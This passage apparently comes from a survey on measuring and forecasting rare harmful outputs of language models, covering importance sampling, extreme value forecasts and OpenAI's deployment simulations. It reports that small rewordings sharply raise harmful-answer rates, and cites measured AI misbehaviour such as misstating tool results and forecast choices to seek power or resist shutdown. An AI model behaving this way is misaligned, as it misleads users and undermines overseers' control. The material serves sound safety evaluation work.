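Angell and colleagues use the model under test as the proposal, but alter its internal activations while it runs so that it refuses less often. This keeps the harmful replies close in style to those the original model would write. They can bring the proposal closer to the original in two ways. One is to average the altered model's probabilities with the original's at each token. If the original's share of the average is $\alpha$, no token's ratio $p/q$ can exceed $1/\alpha$, so the proposal can produce everything the original can. This limit is weak for long replies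 because the ratios multiply. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit on the weight of a ten-token reply is already 1,024. The other way is to switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. Every later token then has a ratio of exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the tokens before the switch.

This leaves three numbers to choose: the strength of the alteration, $\alpha$, and the switching point. Angell and colleagues look for the combination with the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_A \| q)$, the quantity that limits the precision. They draw outputs from many random combinations, weight the harmful ones, and choose the combination $\phi$ that minimises

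$$-\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}_A(y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i \mid x).$$

They prefer the proposal that gives the highest probability to the harmful replies the original model would be most likely to write. They make this choice once per model, using a tenth of the requests, and apply it to all the requests. For every model, the chosen proposal had a lower error at 500 outputs than alternatives with other strengths. But the search itself uses importance sampling, so if none of the candidate combinations produces a certain kind of harmful reply, that kind has no influence on the choice.

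Importance sampling with 1,000 outputs per request gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from plain sampling with 10,000. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than plain sampling, and they estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. The reduction in computation is smaller, because the evaluator also has to search for a proposal and compute each output's probability under both models.

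The comparison leaves out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful outputs, which is 82 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B. These requests have the rarest harmful outputs, so a blind spot in the proposal would be hardest to notice there. The omission can also make accurate estimates look too low. If a request's true probability is 1 in 100,000, plain sampling finds a case in 10,000 tries about a tenth of the time, and the resulting estimate is at least 1 in 10,000. A correct estimate from importance sampling would then look at least ten times too low. The agreement is therefore good evidence for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 and above, but there was no reliable reference below that.

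The method also worked on misbehaviour that the prompts didn't request. Angell and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two traits, sycophancy and hallucination. One question asks about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a reply counted as showing the trait only if it scored at least 50 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

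### Small changes of wording

Estimates that take little compute make it possible to compare many versions of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a chatbot from xAI, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. It refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording to 0.28 with the worst rewording. That rewording replaced "best way" with "leading method" and made similar substitutions. Phi-4's estimate for the same question rose from $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.19 with a different rewording.

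Plain sampling confirms the high figures. Across 100 requests with 100 outputs each, 11 percent of the original wordings got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61 percent of the worst rewordings. The low figures are unconfirmed, and they would be too low if the proposal missed part of the class. But even if Llama's true probability for the original wording were 1 in 10,000, the rewording would have raised it nearly 3,000-fold. The probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats the question in general. Angell and colleagues also use these estimates to forecast the risk on untested prompts.

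The paper lists several limits. The method requires access to the model's weights, since the proposal is an altered copy of the model. The experiments used prompts on which misbehaviour was common enough to check by plain sampling, so the results don't describe ordinary traffic. They covered only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first. The method could extend to conversations, with another model simulating the user, but the importance weights would then multiply over every turn and probably become much more uneven.

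Judge errors, the other limit they mention, do more damage in importance sampling than in plain sampling. In the first worked example, half of the 500 outputs are harmless. If the proposal also produces these in the right proportions, each has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a harmful one. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs will make at least one false flag in 22 percent of runs, and a single false flag adds 0.004 to the estimate, forty times the true probability. These false flags are easy to spot if a person reads the flagged outputs with the largest weights.

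### A retest and an alternative

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the same method against one of their own. They estimated the probability that a small model that writes children's stories produces a toxic one. From a million plain samples, they estimated it at about 1.2 in 100,000. The proposal produced toxic stories 45 percent of the time, and its effective sample size was 747 out of 14,336 outputs, which would suggest an error of about 4 percent. Yet the estimates from 40 repeated runs had a standard deviation three times the true probability, compared with about 2.4 times, by the binomial formula, for plain sampling with the same number of outputs. The proposal was no more accurate than plain sampling because it produced toxic stories in the wrong proportions.

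The results on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 outputs per run, are harder to interpret. The average estimate was 31 percent too low for a disinformation request and 44 percent too low for a request in the hate and harassment category. But only 2.3 percent of the proposal's replies to the disinformation request were harmful, compared with 2.6 percent of the original model's. A proposal that hardly favours the class has little advantage over sampling from the original model, so the low estimates may reflect how the method was tuned more than a fault in the method.

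They also redefined the class after sampling, as a developer might when a safety policy changes. They lowered the toxicity threshold on another story prompt and reused the old outputs. The estimate was 3 percent off for the original class but 58 percent too low for the enlarged one because, as in the example above, a proposal tuned to the worst stories rarely generates the milder ones that the new threshold adds.

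Liu and colleagues' alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, draws every token from the model under test. It starts many replies at once, each carrying an equal share of the total probability. At fixed checkpoints it sorts the unfinished replies into groups, copies replies in groups with few members, drops some in crowded groups, and then divides each group's total share equally among its members. The estimate is the sum of the shares of the finished replies that belong to the class. It is correct on average however the replies are grouped, so a new definition of the class needs no new outputs. The grouping does affect precision. When Liu and colleagues grouped the stories by the model's internal activations and later by the toxicity score, the method was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. When they used the toxicity score throughout, it needed more than twice as many outputs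 as plain sampling, because an unfinished story often shows no sign of what is coming and its score is then a poor predictor of the finished story's.

### Random prompts and greedy outputs

In all these experiments the prompt is fixed and the output varies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, do the opposite. They draw the prompt at random from a distribution $D$ and take the model's single most probable next token, $M(x)$. The quantity they estimate is the share of prompts on which this is a particular token $t$:

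$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,M(x) = t\,].$$

For any one prompt, the class probability is 0 or 1, so we estimate how rare the bad prompts are. Their rarity matters because an attacker or a change in how people use the model can make rare prompts common.

They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions whose tokens are independent, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. For each combination they chose up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion prompts. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce the target token even once in most cases.

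Two of the four methods are forms of importance sampling over prompts. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes a token more likely at each position the more it raises the target's score, and treats the positions separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can also account for combinations of tokens. It samples prompts with probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target token and $T$ sets how strongly the method favours high scores. That distribution cannot be sampled directly, so MHIS moves from prompt to prompt by proposing to change one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it visit prompts with the right frequencies in the long run.

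The other two methods do not need to find a prompt that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final internal activation for each of $n$ prompts and splits it into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It then pairs each part along that direction with every remainder, as if the two were independent, and counts the pairs that would produce the target. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion pairs. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline that records how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each prompt, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

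Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat q$ of a true probability $q$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $q/\hat q - \ln(q/\hat q) - 1$, which is zero when $\hat q = q$. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
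| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD. QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than always guessing the same number. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. QLD remained worse than importance sampling even with many more prompts, so its weakness is the assumption of independence.

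The ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton handled zeros. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so they first fitted a correction to each method's outputs using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero. Both forms of importance sampling often found no triggering prompts for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while QLD's estimates were generally too high. QLD beat Parulekar and Liu's new method when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, but their method did better on the one- and four-layer models when the loss treated errors in both directions about equally. An evaluator worried about catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that errs high, but would need to disclose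 that bias when reporting the estimate.

Wu and Hilton, who did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), give an extreme case where importance sampling must fail: a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that yields a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. For this reason, ARC is more interested in methods like QLD, although they did worse than importance sampling in the experiment. ARC acknowledges that it didn't try more advanced importance samplers, which might have widened the gap. Real harms take more than one token and real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to chatbots.

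### Sampling from a tilted distribution

The same kind of random walk also works on outputs. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from physics to sample whole texts from a tilted version of the model,

$$p_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\, e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\, p(y \mid x),$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a score, such as how hard the text is to read, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add to one. A negative $\lambda$ favours high scores. At $\lambda = -1$, a text that scores three points higher than another becomes about 20 times as probable relative to it as it was under the original model.

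The walk starts from any text. At each step it cuts the text at a random place and lets the model write a new ending. If the old text scores $\phi$ and the new one $\phi'$, and both have the same length, it accepts the new one with probability

$$\min\big(1,\; e^{-\lambda(\phi' - \phi)}\big).$$

The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model wrote the ending. An evaluator therefore needs only to have the model continue a text, without access to its weights or token probabilities.

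To recover probabilities under the original model, Dorman and colleagues run walks at many values $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_K$ and pool the results. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the texts comes from the walk at $\lambda_j$, each text has the importance weight

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-\lambda_j \phi(y)} / Z(\lambda_j)}.$$

The constants $Z(\lambda_j)$ are unknown, but each is an average over the original model's texts. A program can estimate these averages with the same weights, so it solves for all the constants together.

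They tried this on a story model with 8 million parameters, which continued one story opening for 100 tokens. They scored each text in two ways: by its probability under the model, and by the automated readability index, which uses the lengths of words and sentences to estimate the reading age a text needs. For each score, plain sampling and the tilted walks each generated about 400 million tokens. Plain sampling found few or no examples of the most extreme scores. The walks reached scores orders of magnitude rarer, with much narrower confidence intervals. But doubling the length of the walks changed some estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%, so those estimates are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

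The least readable texts were often highly repetitive. One contained a very long character name that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such texts a fairly high probability, even though no children's story in the training data looked like this. A filter could look for repeated tokens, which takes less computation than measuring the readability of a finished story.

This approach suits scores that change gradually. If the judge only answers yes or no, the score stays the same until the walk reaches the class, so it cannot guide the walk there. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoother substitute score, but the result then depends on how well the substitute tracks the judge. Long replies would also slow the walk, because a cut near the beginning of a reply discards almost everything the walk has found.

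### Lowering the probability in training

A method for finding rare bad outputs can also help train a model to produce fewer of them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, a second model scores them, and training lowers the probability of those with low scores. As the model improves, it produces bad outputs so rarely that training has few examples of them to use. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a proposal alongside the model. The proposal is trained to approximate a tilted distribution proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how much extra weight low-scoring outputs get. Training then directly lowers the model's probability of the outputs sampled from the proposal.

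In a toy test with two-token replies to one prompt, Zhao and colleagues could compute the total probability of a list of offensive words exactly. Standard training lowered it quickly and then stalled, while their method kept lowering it without reducing the average score. On two chat models of 135 million and about one billion parameters, their method gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs, even with half as many updates to the model. That advantage depended on training until extra updates brought little benefit; in settings further from that point, standard methods with twice the updates did better. The tests identified bad outputs with the same score that training had optimised, so some of the measured improvement could come from replies that the scoring model overrates, and a separate judge would be needed to measure how much.

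## Forecasting from a test set to deployment scale

A widely used model receives billions of prompts, while a safety test contains hundreds or thousands. Even if an evaluator knew the exact class probability for every test prompt, the test would probably not include the worst prompts users will send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot with refusals that one prompt in 100 million can get past. A test of a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred.

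A test with no harmful outputs is still informative, because some prompts are more likely to produce one than others. One test prompt may have a 1 in a billion probability of producing a harmful output, and another 1 in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among a much larger set of prompts.

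### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Let $p(x)$ be the class probability for the prompt $x$, and let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ reaches:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,p(x) \ge Q(n)\,] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

A test of 1,000 prompts gives a fair idea of $Q(100)$, a rough one of $Q(1{,}000)$ and no direct information about $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

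$$\psi(x) = -\log\big(-\log p(x)\big),$$

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one half has 0.4, and 0.99 has 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can go on rising without ever implying a probability above 1.

The method assumes that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. If $S(\psi)$ is that share, then

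$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. One of its main theorems is that if the distribution of the highest of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. One is the Gumbel family, whose upper tail is close to $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$. The logarithm of that expression is linear in $\psi$, with slope $-1/\beta$.

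The theorem doesn't determine which family applies. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where the log of the prediction error falls linearly with the log of the amount of training. Picking the worst of $n$ prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but support for it depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

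The evaluator ranks the $m$ test prompts by score, assigns the $i$-th highest a share of $i/(m+1)$, and fits the line to the ten highest by least squares. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the top 1 percent of test prompts reach a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1 percent reach $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extrapolating the line, each further tenfold increase cuts it by a third again.

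| One prompt in | reaches a probability of | $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 (test) | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 0.065 | 2.7 |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 0.45 | 0.8 |

The same line gives the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is above any threshold. Here, about one prompt in 2.4 billion would get a harmful answer more than half the time. An evaluator can also draw probabilities from the forecast and put them into the formula for the probability of at least one case in $n$ uses.

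The forecasts are sensitive to the few scores that determine the line. If the top 0.1 percent had reached $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would be 0.003 instead of 0.017. The straight line also implies that, with enough prompts, some prompt will elicit the behavior almost every time. If the model's probability never exceeded 1 percent on any prompt, the table's forecast of 0.017 at 100,000 prompts would already be too high.

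### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts per substance. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

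On average, the forecast differed from the actual value by 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts, was off by 2.4 powers of ten, or about 250-fold. Ordinary prompts dominate the log-normal fit, and they carry little information about the extremes. The gap between the two methods was wider for the share of prompts above a threshold, where the average error was 0.8 powers of ten for the forecast and 3.7 for the log-normal fit.

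Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the error in forecasts for 10,000 prompts. The average error was 2.15 powers of ten with 100 test prompts, no better than the log-normal fit, and 1.29 with 1,000.

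The fitted line gave too low a value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues observe that an unbiased method would be too low half the time. But the exact value of $Q(n)$ would be below the worst of $n$ prompts 63 percent of the time, because that is the chance that $n$ draws include at least one from the top $1/n$. The fitted lines therefore tended to be too high, which is the safer direction for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

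They also tested misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers forecast the model's choices under these prompts on 107 two-option questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of the misaligned option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. On questions where no test prompt had raised that probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions.

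Most of these probabilities were large, so the small errors are weak evidence about how well the forecasts work for rare behaviour. The researchers also prefilled each answer up to the choice of letter, so the results don't show how often the model would choose either option without the prefill. The letter a model picks may also not predict what it would do as an agent.

The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking a longer-range forecast would take millions or billions of prompts. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude.

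### Stand-ins for the class probability

The method needs a class probability for every test prompt, and small probabilities are slow to measure by sampling. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues instead used a stand-in that takes one run of the model per prompt. One stand-in was the probability of a fixed sentence stating a key fact, such as an ingredient. Another was the probability of the key word alone, given the words before it in the sentence.

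The probability of the fixed sentence understates the class probability because it excludes every other wording of the same fact, and the size of the gap varies from prompt to prompt. A prompt that asks for a story might often lead the model to reveal the fact, but almost never in that sentence. Such a prompt could be among the ten most dangerous in the test and still not be among the ten that determine the line. The probability of the key word can be far higher than the probability of a harmful reply, because it is conditional on the model having already begun to comply.

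Jones and colleagues checked the approach with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts missed by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while using the highest probability in the test as the forecast missed by a factor of about 3. When the worst deployment prompt had a probability above one half and no test prompt did, the forecast was above one half 75 percent of the time. These results support the straight line for probabilities of a few percent or more. They can't support it for rarer outputs, because a sample of 100 will usually contain no cases if the probability is well below 1 percent.

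### A forecast from direct estimates

Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with their importance sampling estimates of how often a judge labels the reply harmful. They pooled the 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, which makes 7,725 prompts, and put a random 30 percent in a test set and the rest in a deployment set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a probability of at most $\tau$, the forecast chance that $n$ new prompts include one above $\tau$ is

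$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

This is the formula for the probability of at least one case in $n$ uses, with the share of prompts above $\tau$ in place of the failure rate. The forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set at several thresholds.

This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues ran. The formula uses the test prompts directly, without fitting a line to them, so it forecasts a probability of zero for any level above the highest test value, however large $n$ is. The deployment prompts were also nearly all rewordings of requests in the test set. Each request had 25 rewordings, split at random, so the chance that a given request had none in the test set was $0.7^{25}$, or about 1 in 7,500. Splitting by request would have been a harder test.

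Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the extreme value method. That seems right, but an evaluator would have to watch for a selection effect, because the ten highest estimates in a test will tend to include the ones that were too high by chance, and importance sampling occasionally produces very large overestimates.

### When real prompts differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and leave the effect of a difference to later work. Schwarzer and Niekum examined what can go wrong with and without that assumption. They split the error in the forecast of the highest score into three parts:

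$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G.$$

$T$ is noise from having only ten scores and a random worst prompt. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor, and with ten scores its average is positive, which helps to explain why the forecasts above ran high. $C$ comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. $G$ is the error from a rare kind of prompt that the test misses, and it always makes the forecast too low. An example could be prompts in a language where the model's refusals are weak.

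They then applied the method to 85,601 real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The class was replies that begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was between 5 times (Gemma 3 1B) and 246 times (Gemma 3 27B) the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

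Those forecasts used only 44 test prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the test, too large a share to represent a tail well. With larger tests, the forecasts were mostly too high instead. For Qwen3-0.6B and a similar offensive-word score, forecasts for ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that such scores approach a ceiling, as in the example of a model that never exceeds 1 percent, but their checks were too noisy to confirm it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the method will overestimate the risk when it errs.

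The problem gets worse if the test and deployment distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be as close as you like by standard measures, yet the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches can differ between them by any amount if $n$ is large enough. Their construction adds a high-scoring group that makes up only $2/n$ of the deployment prompts, which hardly changes the overall distribution but determines the worst case. So even if test prompts resemble real ones overall, a forecast of the worst prompt can still be wrong. In an experiment with a model that had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled when they took the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others.

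Their own remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic WildChat prompts, their first runs produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the error on the toxic prompts about threefold, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Training against a score can make it a less reliable measure of the behaviour, so they recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

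Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) search for the rare prompts instead of extrapolating to them. They turn random numbers into strings of tokens, send them to the model, keep the prompts with the most extreme replies, generate more prompts from the same region and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, and a fifth of the prompts after three rounds produce replies past the threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 2 in 10,000. They measured excessively long and repetitive replies, and their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. They warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use, since no user writes prompts this way.

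### Rates predicted before release and seen afterwards

OpenAI has compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use, averaged over conversations instead of for the worst prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A model judge labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share with each label was the forecast. After the release, the same judge labelled real conversations with the new model to measure the actual rates. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

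The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the release but before they looked at the real rates.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
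| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across three releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was the 21-fold miss in the last row. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases that could be compared. OpenAI's usual test, made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, got 7 of the 13 right. Three of its six misses were on extremist content, where it had recorded no failures for any model.

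Williams and colleagues had predicted that the forecasts would beat the assumption that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The forecasts did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66). Most of their advantage was in behaviours whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The same judge labeled replies before and after the release, so a good match shows that the method predicts how often the judge flags replies. If the judge flagged 2 harmless replies in 100,000, those errors would account for over 40 percent of the rate for extremist content.

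The study also tested whether old prompts can replace new ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from both its own period of use and the previous model's. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools behaved. If the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the change in prompts would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. Even WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave useful forecasts, with an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent conversations.

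This is good evidence that prompts change slowly enough between releases of the same product to forecast average rates, but much weaker evidence for forecasts of the worst prompt. A new kind of prompt that makes up one in a million uses barely changes an average, but it can include the worst prompt in a billion.

Sample size limits replaying conversations, just as it limits plain sampling. By the rule of three, which OpenAI applies in a companion post on public data, replaying 100,000 conversations reliably catches only behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000. OpenAI considers its method unsuitable for behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, as in importance sampling. They add that this would still miss failures that arise only when a new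 ability leads users to send prompts unlike any in the old conversations.

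## What infinitely many possible outputs do and do not prove

There are several formal arguments, none based on measurement, that a language model must fail because it can produce infinitely many outputs or receive infinitely many inputs. Most are valid, but they show only that failure is possible or that it happens on infinitely many inputs, and neither fact gives the probability of failure. A few other arguments put a lower bound on the probability of a class of outputs, but they need stronger assumptions about the model and its training data.

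### Every text has a positive probability

Softmax turns a model's scores into token probabilities using exponentials, which are positive however low the score. A model that samples from its full distribution can therefore produce any finite text, including any harmful text, in reply to any prompt.

The argument guarantees each output only a tiny probability. If the scores at each step lie within a range $R$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then at temperature 1 every token has a probability of at least $e^{-R}/V$. For $R = 30$ and $V = 50{,}000$, that is about 2 in $10^{18}$, so the guaranteed minimum for a ten-token text plus its end marker is about 1 in $10^{195}$. The argument also applies equally to every model that uses softmax, so it can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. For example, it shows that even the most dangerous model has a positive probability of refusing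 every harmful request.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply the argument to hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods. A model that gives every text a positive probability has a positive probability of hallucinating, but if that probability is small, it will rarely hallucinate. They conclude that research should focus on how often models hallucinate.

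Many deployed systems don't meet the premise. Truncation and length caps rule out many texts, as in the toy model, and rounding can do the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to zero, so the system can never sample a token that scores far enough below the top one.

These exceptions mean that not every text is possible, but they don't make a model safe. Top-k sampling with $k = 10$ still allows $10^{200}$ different texts of 200 tokens, and Nazeri and colleagues found harmful replies under that setting. To show that a harmful class has zero probability, an evaluator would have to show that truncation removes every member of the class.

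### Enough tries

A second argument adds repeated sampling. If a class of outputs has a fixed probability $p > 0$ and outputs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ outputs falls in the class is $1 - (1-p)^n$. This tends to 1 as $n$ grows, so an output in the class eventually occurs with probability 1.

How much later depends on $p$. Let $W$ be the average number of outputs up to and including the first case. The first output always counts, and with probability $1-p$ it is not a case and the wait starts again, so

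$$W = 1 + (1-p)\,W, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad W = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The table applies this to a service that produces a billion outputs a day.

| Probability per output | Average wait | Chance of a case within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 86 seconds | practically 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.7 years | 97% |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 270 million years | 4 in 100 million |
| 1 in $10^{60}$ | $3 \times 10^{48}$ years | 4 in $10^{48}$ |

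The argument is a good reason to expect the event in the first two rows. In the last row, "sooner or later" means never in practice, although the mathematics is the same.

The probability in the last row is close to that of the ordinary 200-token answer in the first section, so nobody will ever see that exact answer twice. Outputs from a harmful class made up of such texts can still appear often, because the $p$ that determines the wait for one is the probability of the whole class.

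The argument also depends on $p$ staying fixed. Companies replace their models, and if the replacements improve fast enough, the event may never happen. Suppose the chance of the event is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance that it ever happens is at most the sum of the yearly chances, 2 percent. For the same reason, a text may never end if its chance of stopping shrinks too fast. The probability can also rise, for example when users reword a prompt until it works.

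### A wrong answer for every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use infinity differently. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning that a program can take any input and always finish with an answer. A second function $f$, the "ground truth", gives the only correct answer to each input. The model hallucinates if, however much training data it has seen, it gets at least one input wrong. They prove that for every computable model there is a computable $f$ for which the model gets infinitely many inputs wrong.

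The proof is a diagonal argument, like the one showing that no list contains every infinitely long text. The models go in one list, with a separate entry for a model after each amount of training, and the inputs go in another. All the answers in this example are numbers, and the correct answer to input $i$ is the smallest number that none of models 1 to $i$ gives.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
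|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

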